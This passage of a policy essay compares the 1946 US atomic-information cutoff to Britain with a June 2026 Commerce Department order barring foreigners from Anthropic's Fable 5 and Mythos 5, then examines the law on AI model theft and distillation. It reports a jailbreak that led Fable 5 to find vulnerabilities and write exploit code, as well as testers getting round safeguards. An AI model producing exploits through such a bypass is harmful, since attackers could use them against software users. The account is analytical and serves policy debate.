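| Alan Nunn May | British | British project | Cambridge, Montreal | No; Gouzenko had exposed him |
| Engelbert Broda | Austrian | British project | Cambridge | No; he spied during the war |
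| John Cairncross | British | British government | London | No; his atomic reports came from the early British project |
| David Greenglass | American | US Army | Los Alamos | No |
| Theodore Hall | American | Manhattan Project | Los Alamos | No |
| Oscar Seborer | American | US Army | Los Alamos | No |
| George Koval | American | US Army | Oak Ridge, Ohio | No |
| Russell McNutt | American | Kellex | New York | No |
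| Clarence Hiskey | American | Manhattan Project | New York, Chicago | No |

Half of these twelve people worked for the United States and half for Britain or Canada. But this count gives Hiskey the same weight as Fuchs, who did more damage than anyone else on the list. Haynes adds that for a couple of years during the war, most Soviet successes came from Britain.

Broda's case shows how weak British precautions were. British police and MI5 had watched him since 1938 as the suspected leader of a group of Austrian communists in London. When he joined the atomic team at Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory, his employers assured the security services that he would not work on the more secret part of the project. But the scientists there talked freely about all their work.

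American officials shared this weakness because they accepted British clearances without inquiry. The Joint Committee's staff explained that the Manhattan Project had received written assurances about Fuchs, Pontecorvo and Nunn May and had not asked what they were based on, because Britain was a sovereign country. The Americans could have asked for the evidence without ending the exchange. They could also remove a suspect quietly. After the FBI saw Hiskey meeting a Soviet officer, the Army called him up and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war.

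The cutoff came too late to prevent any of the wartime thefts. After August 1946 it could affect only the few spies still active in Britain who would otherwise have received American information. The best defence of the policy is still that Fuchs would very probably have passed much of the Americans' weapons research to Moscow if they had kept sending it to Harwell.

The cutoff could have protected only what American scientists learned between 1946 and early 1950, including improvements to atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs was already in prison when Teller and Ulam thought of the successful hydrogen bomb design, so the cutoff was not what kept it from him.

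### How much time espionage saved

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The press report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* gives his reasoning that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". This explains why Fuchs was useful, but not how Dean arrived at his estimate.

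The following April, the Joint Committee's staff estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass had together saved the Soviet Union "18 months as a minimum". The staff judged that if American scientists had known early in the war what Soviet scientists had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along. They did not know how Soviet scientists had used the stolen material, and they included Pontecorvo without proof that he had passed anything on.

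Their report also reprinted an estimate by William Laurence, the *New York Times* science writer, that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union at least three years and possibly ten. The ten-year figure would mean that the Soviet Union might not have had a bomb until 1959. Laurence wrote that Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos put the saving at a year or more.

Attlee was more cautious. When a member of Parliament asked for an official account of what the spies had known, he replied that the government could only guess what atomic knowledge the Soviet Union had, and that publishing those guesses might give away more (Hansard, 1951).

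Later estimates are no more exact. The Federation of American Scientists says that, "according to some estimates", the spies together saved the Soviet project about two years. The historian David Holloway, who interviewed several Soviet bomb scientists, believes espionage saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote at the time that espionage had provided "very important guidelines" for its research. Since the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian scientists and intelligence officers have argued bitterly over who deserves the credit, so their recollections should be read with some caution.

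The Soviet Union also lacked uranium. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway says Soviet leaders did not know in August 1945 where they would get enough. A Soviet mission had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, recalled that Kurchatov thought this find saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. A stolen bomb design could not bring the first test forward if the plutonium was not ready.

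Holloway adds that the Soviet Union pursued every route to the bomb, as the Americans had. This weakens the Joint Committee's estimate, because the committee assumed the spies had let Soviet scientists avoid many of the Americans' costly false starts.

Another possible measure is how badly the Americans misjudged the date of the first Soviet test. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast by physicists that the Soviet Union would need about five years. In 1948 Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago, thought the earliest date was 1952 and said he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. By 1949, Houghton writes, the consensus was that 1953 was the earliest probable date. The test that August came about two years before the physicists' date and almost four before the consensus date. But the forecasters had made other mistakes besides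 overlooking the spies. Groves, for example, had claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium.

All these figures concern what the Soviet Union gained from thefts that mostly took place before the McMahon Act. They do not show how much the Act delayed the Soviet Union afterwards. It probably delayed the first Soviet bomb very little, because spies had already passed on the design.

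The hydrogen bomb is a better test, because Soviet scientists seem to have worked out the successful design themselves. They reached it about three years after Teller and Ulam and tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test. The first Soviet atomic bomb, built with the help of stolen plans, came four years after the American one. The comparison is rough, since by 1951 the Soviet Union had laboratories and factories it had lacked in 1945.

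Secrecy could have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb by at most about three years, and probably by less, since Soviet scientists also had to solve the engineering problems. Fuchs's reports may even have added to the delay by encouraging them to spend years on the tube design. The third claim therefore does not hold for the atomic bomb. It is plausible for the hydrogen bomb, though secrecy within the United States contributed more to the delay than the cutoff did.

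### The costs of secrecy

Holmes writes that Britain had hoped to avoid the expense of repeating American work, and no reliable total exists for what it spent doing so. The Americans lost whatever British scientists would have contributed. The wartime record suggests this might have been considerable, since the Joint Committee's staff reported that qualified American scientists were "almost unanimous" in thinking that the bomb could not have been ready in time without their British and Canadian colleagues.

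Nor can anyone put a price on the damage to British trust, which Bevin's complaint of 1947 had made plain.

Secrecy within the United States also had drawbacks. Scientists had warned politicians that sweeping secrecy would hurt American weapons work. Oppenheimer had made a similar argument during the war, when he persuaded Groves to let leading scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across specialities. That freedom probably helped them build the bomb faster, but it also gave Fuchs more to report. Shapin writes that after Fuchs's arrest, political vetting and tighter divisions between projects put the growth of the American arsenal at risk, just when the laboratories needed as many good scientists as they could find.

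The FBI investigated more than 140,000 people in less than two years, according to Roebke's *To the Grave* (2021), and many left-wing physicists lost their jobs or clearances. Roebke also describes how the Atomic Energy Commission suppressed documents about doctors who had injected terminally ill patients with plutonium, a use of secrecy that protected the government from embarrassment.

Even the Joint Committee had trouble getting information. In 1951 its members asked how many nuclear weapons the country had and where they were. George Marshall, the Defense Secretary, refused to tell them on security grounds, although they had a legal right to ask. His refusal made it harder for Congress to judge whether the weapons programme was working.

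Slow declassification kept American scientists working on controlled fusion from learning from Soviet scientists who were ahead of them. Researchers were trying to produce energy from a controlled form of the reaction that powers the hydrogen bomb, and the American work was secret until 1958. That year American, British and Soviet scientists presented similar research at a conference in Geneva. A physicist who had been at Los Alamos recalled in Inference that "the Russians had more to teach us than we them".

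### Leverage over British vetting

Defenders of the cutoff can also point out that Britain's desire for American information helped bring about the security talks of 1950 and 1951 and the move to positive vetting.

This was a real gain, and it addressed the problem that had let Fuchs in. The Joint Committee's staff concluded from the spy cases that choosing trustworthy people mattered more than fences or document control. Only a few hundred of the roughly 200,000 people in the wartime projects could have betrayed a wide range of vital secrets, so it would have been manageable to vet that group carefully.

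But the leverage came from the hope of renewed sharing, and the 1946 Act offered very little, because it set no security standard that Britain could meet to regain access. American officials could have applied similar pressure by continuing to share and threatening to stop unless British vetting improved.

The fourth claim is therefore reasonable for secrecy about weapon design, where a few years' lead mattered and the hydrogen bomb design may have stayed secret until Soviet scientists found their own. It is much weaker for research such as controlled fusion. The clearest gain from the cutoff was that Fuchs learned less at Harwell than he otherwise would have, though nobody knows how much this delayed the Soviet program. But the United States lost twelve years of close work with British weapon scientists, and better vetting might have protected the same information with less harm to that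 cooperation.

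## The June 2026 order that cut allies off from two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US government again barred its closest allies from a technology it considered dangerous, this time a commercial product. The ban lasted less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, telling it not to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a government licence. The models are programs that answer questions and write computer code. Lutnick made no exception for Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership.

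### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, whose members use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April.

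Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Washington time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes an order that covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, and contained no details of the security concern behind it. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

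Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, but kept its other models available. Even the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, reportedly lost access to Mythos during the dispute, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*.

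After two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The approved organisations were all American, so the British government could not use the model, although a British engineer at one of those organisations could. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place even though it had the stronger safeguards, perhaps because the department could name everyone on a short list of Mythos users but not every member of the general public. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

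He lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic accepted security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company's own list includes giving government testers early access to its most capable models, quickly reporting serious ways around its safeguards, and setting aside computing power for government research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 went back to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government.

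### The two reported reasons

The government never published a full explanation. Officials and journalists gave two, and they describe different dangers.

The better documented one is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should prevent. On 13 June David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner had warned the government about a jailbreak of Fable 5. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to deal with it, and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had refused. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon researchers had written the report on the jailbreak. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

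Sacks compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and that eight other models it tested, some much weaker than Fable 5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial reason to play down the problem. More than a hundred cybersecurity specialists also urged the government to lift the ban, which suggests that people who knew the field considered Anthropic's view at least reasonable.

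Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

The other explanation is that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this claim to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Albergotti could not establish which organisation had gained access, how it did so, or how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. Mythos 5 was only three days old when the letter arrived, so if the report is true, the group may well have used the earlier model released in April.

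Officials confirmed very little of this on the record. An American official told reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. No official publicly confirmed the suspicion about China.

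The jailbreak explains why Anthropic's main technical remedy was a new classifier for Fable 5. It is a weaker explanation for why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was already restricted to trusted partners. A suspicion of Chinese access would explain that better. But the two products share one underlying model, and an official in a hurry might have named both to be safe.

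Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the earlier dispute.

Neither the jailbreak nor the suspected Chinese access has been shown to involve the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copied the weights could run the model on his own machines indefinitely, whereas someone who gets around the safeguards or obtains an unauthorized account still depends on Anthropic's computers, and the company can shut him out. In June 2026 Anthropic could still end all use of both models by switching them off, and it did so within hours.

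### A licence requirement by private letter

An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls for products with both civilian and military uses. The bureau usually publishes a list of what it controls, and exporters check their products against it.

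The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement starts immediately, without public consultation. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, explains that the bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. The letter to Anthropic instead applied to every foreign customer.

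Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments normally review export licence applications. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter did not need their formal approval and that this one had not gone through such a review.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

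The rule on military intelligence is an odd reason to stop a law firm in Canada from using a chatbot. Lutnick did not explain in the letter how he thought military intelligence might use the models. The government could argue that a user anywhere might lend an account to a Chinese agent, so only a worldwide ban would be safe. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but says that nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreigner.

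The order covered foreigners living in the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If someone at an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to the colleague's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, although some press reports said that only citizens could keep their access.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

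The legal dispute depended on what, if anything, Anthropic exports when a customer in London types a question and receives an answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because a company that sends them abroad hands over the technology itself. But the customer in London uses Fable 5 without receiving its weights. A control on weights alone would not have stopped her, but it would have barred some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from their work. Rozenshtein pointed out that those researchers might include the people best able to repair the safeguards.

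In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration added the weights of advanced models to the control list as part of a wider rule on AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". As a result, the list had no category for the model the administration wanted to restrict thirteen months later.

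The government could also try to control individual answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item, so an answer containing a working method of attack might qualify. The department would then presumably have to say which controlled items the answers helped with, but Lutnick's letter named only the two models.

That left remote access, and the department's own past statements weighed against treating it as an export. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software was not an export as long as the customer received no underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. That January, the House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that members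 did not think the department already had this power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that access does give away some of the technology because a rival could put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers giving a foreigner source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. A determined engineer can work back from object code to something like the source, so the essay argues that it would be inconsistent to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly because somebody might laboriously learn from them.

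The critics have the better reading of the existing rules, but whether those rules should cover remote use is a separate question. They date from a time when using someone else's software over the internet rarely gave a foreign government anything it could turn into a weapon. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could give it exactly that. Congress could decide to control such services openly, as the House bill would have allowed.

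Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada who had used Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority and that the models were arguably "informational materials", which Congress had protected in a separate law on sanctions. The department lifted the controls a week later, leaving much less for a judge to decide. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, several members of Congress had already asked about the order's legal basis and called it a "significant new application" of export law.

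The order had some effect as a warning even after it ended. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed a separate executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The scheme was voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

### Britain's reported request and the "trusted partners"

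*The Daily Telegraph* reported that Keir Starmer's government had spent the weekend after the order lobbying for British access, and that a source put the chance of special treatment at zero. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeated the story. Britain received no exemption. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from an Australian policy institute, reported that the British government denied having sought one but confirmed that it was in contact with Washington and Anthropic. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since British officials could have asked when access would return without regarding that as a request for an exemption.

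The House of Lords discussed the order on 16 June. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister told peers that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, was one of only a handful of organisations to have examined both models before their release. One peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted Parliament to give the institute power to delay dangerous releases. The minister confirmed that the tests had taken place but did not say what they had found or promise such a law.

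Another peer asked whether Britain had sought an assurance that the Americans would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The minister said that the government was in touch with Washington, but that it was not for her to discuss American decisions on export controls.

Much of the debate was about how to avoid such dependence. Lord Tarassenko argued that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, could lead the training of a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions. The minister agreed to look at his proposal but emphasised hardware more, where the government planned to spend £1.1 billion. She hoped Britain could supply technologies that other countries could not do without. Britain's share of the uranium ore had given it this kind of leverage in 1947.

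Other allies drew similar conclusions. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared dependence on a few advanced models to the weaknesses that the 2008 financial crisis exposed. The European Commission said that safety measures should not discriminate against partners. It had a particular grievance. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away days later.

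Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Évian in France that week. At the meeting, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the most advanced American models. CEPA, a Washington research institute, warned that allies would then have to compete for a place on a list that the United States could change at will. The meeting produced no firm outcome. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that the European leaders who met Trump and the AI companies there did not discuss the order.

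Nine days after the summit, Lutnick used the same phrase in his second letter, writing that he had decided "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). But the partners on his list were American organisations.

### The model that British testers did not receive

After Fable 5 returned, it was still unclear what allied governments would be able to see. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, without first giving it to UK AISI for testing. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a *Financial Times* report, this was the first time an Anthropic model had gone through pre-release evaluation without the institute.

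Some British officials suspected that the company was acting at the American government's request, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a retelling of the same report by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika. They had no confirmation at the time. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them.

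A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. The official said the United States goes first because "they're American companies".

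These reports make it plausible that the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1, but they do not prove it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute had not lost access to every new model, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release the same month. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it had not had Anthropic's latest model, and pointed to Astra.

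A rule that the Americans test first would be much milder than a ban. But UK AISI is most useful before a release, while a company can still fix the problems testers find. If the American review left no time for a British one, the institute would be testing models already on sale. Companies give it models voluntarily, so Britain had no legal means of insisting on access before release.

### How the order compares with 1946

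| | McMahon Act, 1946 | Commerce Department order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mainly the wish to keep a monopoly, with a known spy case in the background | A reported jailbreak, and an unconfirmed suspicion of Chinese access |
| Instrument | A statute passed by Congress | A letter from a cabinet secretary to one company |
| Duration | Twelve years for weapons information | Eighteen days for the licence requirement |
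| What allies already knew | How to design a plutonium bomb, but not how to run large plants | How the models behaved in tests, but not how to build them |
| Route to reversal | A vote in Congress | Another letter |

Both decisions shut out allies under American rules against foreigners in general, and bad allied security does not explain either one well. American officials had stopped sharing atomic information with Britain before the Canadian spy case became public, and in June 2026 nobody publicly accused an allied government of leaking or misusing a model. Because the rules were so general, the allies could do little to get them changed. Better British vetting would not have met the terms of the 1946 Act, and in 2026 the Commerce Department lifted its order after Anthropic, not an allied government, made promises.

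The 2026 cutoff was shorter than the atomic one in large part because Lutnick imposed it by letter, while the atomic cutoff was set by law. Truman needed Congress to restore cooperation, but Lutnick could withdraw his order as soon as he was satisfied. A letter is also easier to repeat, however. The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 made American atomic cooperation fairly dependable. People in Britain could use Fable 5 again in July 2026, but they had no comparable guarantee against another letter.

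The June 2026 order also hurt many more Americans than the 1946 restrictions did. In 1946 the United States could refuse information to Britain and keep using it at home, and the refusal became inconvenient only when uranium ran short. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown took the models away from American companies and security specialists on the first evening. They had strong reasons to press for a quick settlement, as did Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreigners reliably and exclude only them, American customers would have had much less reason to complain, and the allies might have waited longer for access.

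The allies' technical position was weaker in 2026 than in 1946. The British scientists who came home from Los Alamos knew enough to design a bomb. UK AISI's staff had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for dangerous behaviour, but testing a finished model does not teach anyone how to train one. But the allies had lost the use of two products and could turn to others, whereas in 1946 there was no second supplier of atomic weapons information. By Anthropic's account, several models already on the market, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do what had alarmed the government.

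The White House's reported September request about UK AISI resembles the earlier history more closely than the June order does. The refusals of 1945–46 began before any law required them, and the September request likewise had no published legal basis. It also had no announced end date.

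## Whether the theft of an AI model would bring secrecy laws and limits on allies

Suppose someone steals an advanced AI model and the American government finds out. Going by the precedent of 1946, Congress might respond by making AI research secret by law and keeping it from allies. This prediction depends on five premises:

1. The theft becomes known, and the government can say who was responsible.
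2. Existing law looks too weak to deal with it.
3. Congress already has a bill before it that members can tighten.
4. Politicians blame allies or foreign staff.
5. The information can still be enclosed, so a new law would have something left to protect.

Even the atomic history only partly fits these premises, because American officials had stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain before the public heard of any spy. But there is also some recent evidence from the AI industry, which has already seen one conviction for espionage and a series of accusations against Chinese companies.

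### Finding out about a theft

Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner won't find anything missing. Similarly, no laboratory noticed the atomic thefts by Nunn May and Fuchs. Canada learned about Nunn May because a Soviet cipher clerk defected with telegrams, and MI5 learned about Fuchs because Soviet intelligence had reused pages of its cipher key.

A company that did notice a theft would have reasons to keep quiet, especially if it was about to sell shares. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. Federal officials might therefore learn of a theft without the public knowing. Most members of Congress could not react in that case, but the Commerce Secretary could still send a letter like the one he sent Anthropic in June.

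### What American law already covers

In 1946 the War Department could point to real gaps in the Espionage Act. Today, several laws already apply in part to the theft of an AI model.

Restricted Data, the category of atomic information that is secret from its creation, could include some of what an AI model produces. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explained how to build a nuclear weapon might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. They compare this to Howard Morland's article for *The Progressive* and to the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate whose 1976 bomb design the government classified.

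They distinguish between models that people can download and models that stay on a company's computers. If anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from a downloadable model, its weights might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the secrets in them. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only an answer containing those secrets would be Restricted Data.

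The criminal penalties require intent or a reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own warnings could supply that reason, and they quote Anthropic's statement of October 2024 that its models were getting closer to posing nuclear and other weapons risks. Their argument seems weak for a criminal case. On their reading, Judge Warren assumed the publisher had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that Morland's article could cause it, but he was issuing a temporary order and nobody faced prison. Their suggestion matters more for injunctions, which the Attorney General can seek against anyone about to break the Act.

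The category covers only nuclear information, so it does not include methods of training AI or the weights of a model that is dangerous because it can break into computers.

Under the current executive order on classification, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The order does not normally cover model weights that a company trained with its own money. A government contract could bring them under the order, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once used unpaid contracts to control private fusion research.

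The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private work, but only through the patent system. If a government agency believes publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office can order the applicant to keep it secret for a year at a time. A company that keeps its training methods secret and never applies for a patent is not covered by the Act.

Trade-secret law best fits the theft of a model's weights. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes theft of a trade secret with up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect the secret, and a company that guards its servers should be able to prove that it did.

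That law is much weaker against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, because it lets people examine a product to learn how it functions. A company whose rival used false accounts can argue that the examination was dishonest, but the company still sold the rival those answers. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the White House judged in a memorandum that trade-secret and computer-fraud law was inadequate against large-scale distillation.

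Export controls may also apply. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that controls on military and dual-use technology depend on the content of the information, so they apply to a model's answer just as they do to a blueprint. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, and each model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled military data. Nobody checked the answers by building anything from them, so the test shows only that the legal problem exists.

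Legislators would therefore have trouble arguing that the law is too weak to punish someone who steals weights. They could make a better case that it is too weak on distillation and on private AI research that a company or university wants to publish.

### A secrecy law for AI research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, asked whether Congress could deal with private research by copying the Atomic Energy Act. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, and the paper calls research classification a sound policy. Mark and Scher's legal doubts are more persuasive because they would like the policy to succeed.

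Under their proposal, Congress would authorise agencies to classify certain kinds of AI research, including work done outside government. Scientists could publish that research only after the government declassified it. The proposal treats the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent because the act covers private and academic work.

The president could not do this alone. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think AI is plainly such a question. They also reject the Defense Production Act as a substitute, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict what people release.

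The First Amendment is a harder obstacle. Mark and Scher rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The courts treated the source code, which people write and read, as speech. An appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. By analogy, Mark and Scher expect judges to protect training algorithms, which engineers discuss and teach, but not weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that nobody reads. The Bernstein decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

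If they are right, the broadest restrictions in a law modelled on Restricted Data would be the hardest to defend in court. The government could probably forbid a company to release its weights. But an order against publishing a paper on training methods would be a prior restraint, and the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher doubt that it could do so without hard evidence. Judge Warren knew in 1979 what a hydrogen bomb does, but they found no precedent for silencing someone because of a speculative danger, even a danger to everyone's survival.

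A theft would prove that somebody wanted the model, but it would not by itself prove that publishing a research paper would cause a disaster. If the thief then used the model to shut down a power grid, a judge might be much more willing to block publication of the methods behind the model.

Mark and Scher also doubt that officials could keep up. To make an important rule, an agency may have to wait up to 90 days for White House review, give the public 30 to 60 days to comment, and wait up to another 90 days for a second review. By then the methods the rule covers may be out of date. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI from much of this procedure. They admit that enforcement would still be difficult, citing Jack Teixeira, an American airman whose leaks of top-secret documents circulated in online chat rooms in 2023. Someone with a laptop can also begin AI research at home, which was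 never true of enriching uranium.

Prosecutors rarely use the existing law on Restricted Data either. Mark and Scher describe Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli contact. Some contained Restricted Data, but the government charged him with espionage, not under the Atomic Energy Act. A trial can also expose the secret prosecutors want to protect, as MI5 feared in Fuchs's case.

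Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend than a rule making information secret from the moment it is created. Judges allow licensing schemes that restrict speech if officials apply clear standards, decide promptly and have to justify a refusal in court. If Congress wanted to act quickly after a theft, it would have good legal reasons to choose licences and security rules over a new category of secret science.

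### What Congress did after the cases so far

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Between 2022 and 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models, and uploaded them to a personal account. While at Google he was also involved with two technology companies in China. The documents described the systems used to make models but did not include the weights of a finished model.

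Ding's case fully met the first premise, since the government named him and proved what he took, but no secrecy law followed. The conviction may be part of the reason, because prosecutors had shown that a trade-secret law passed in 1996 was enough to convict him. In 1946, by contrast, Patterson could tell senators that the Espionage Act might fail against a careless official.

The accusations of distillation have had more effect on Congress. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models, and consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or imposing sanctions on them. The House committee on China said in a report that the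 department should "treat model extraction as industrial espionage".

In July, Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that a senior White House official had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of secretly using Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than four weeks in total, so any copying must have been quick.

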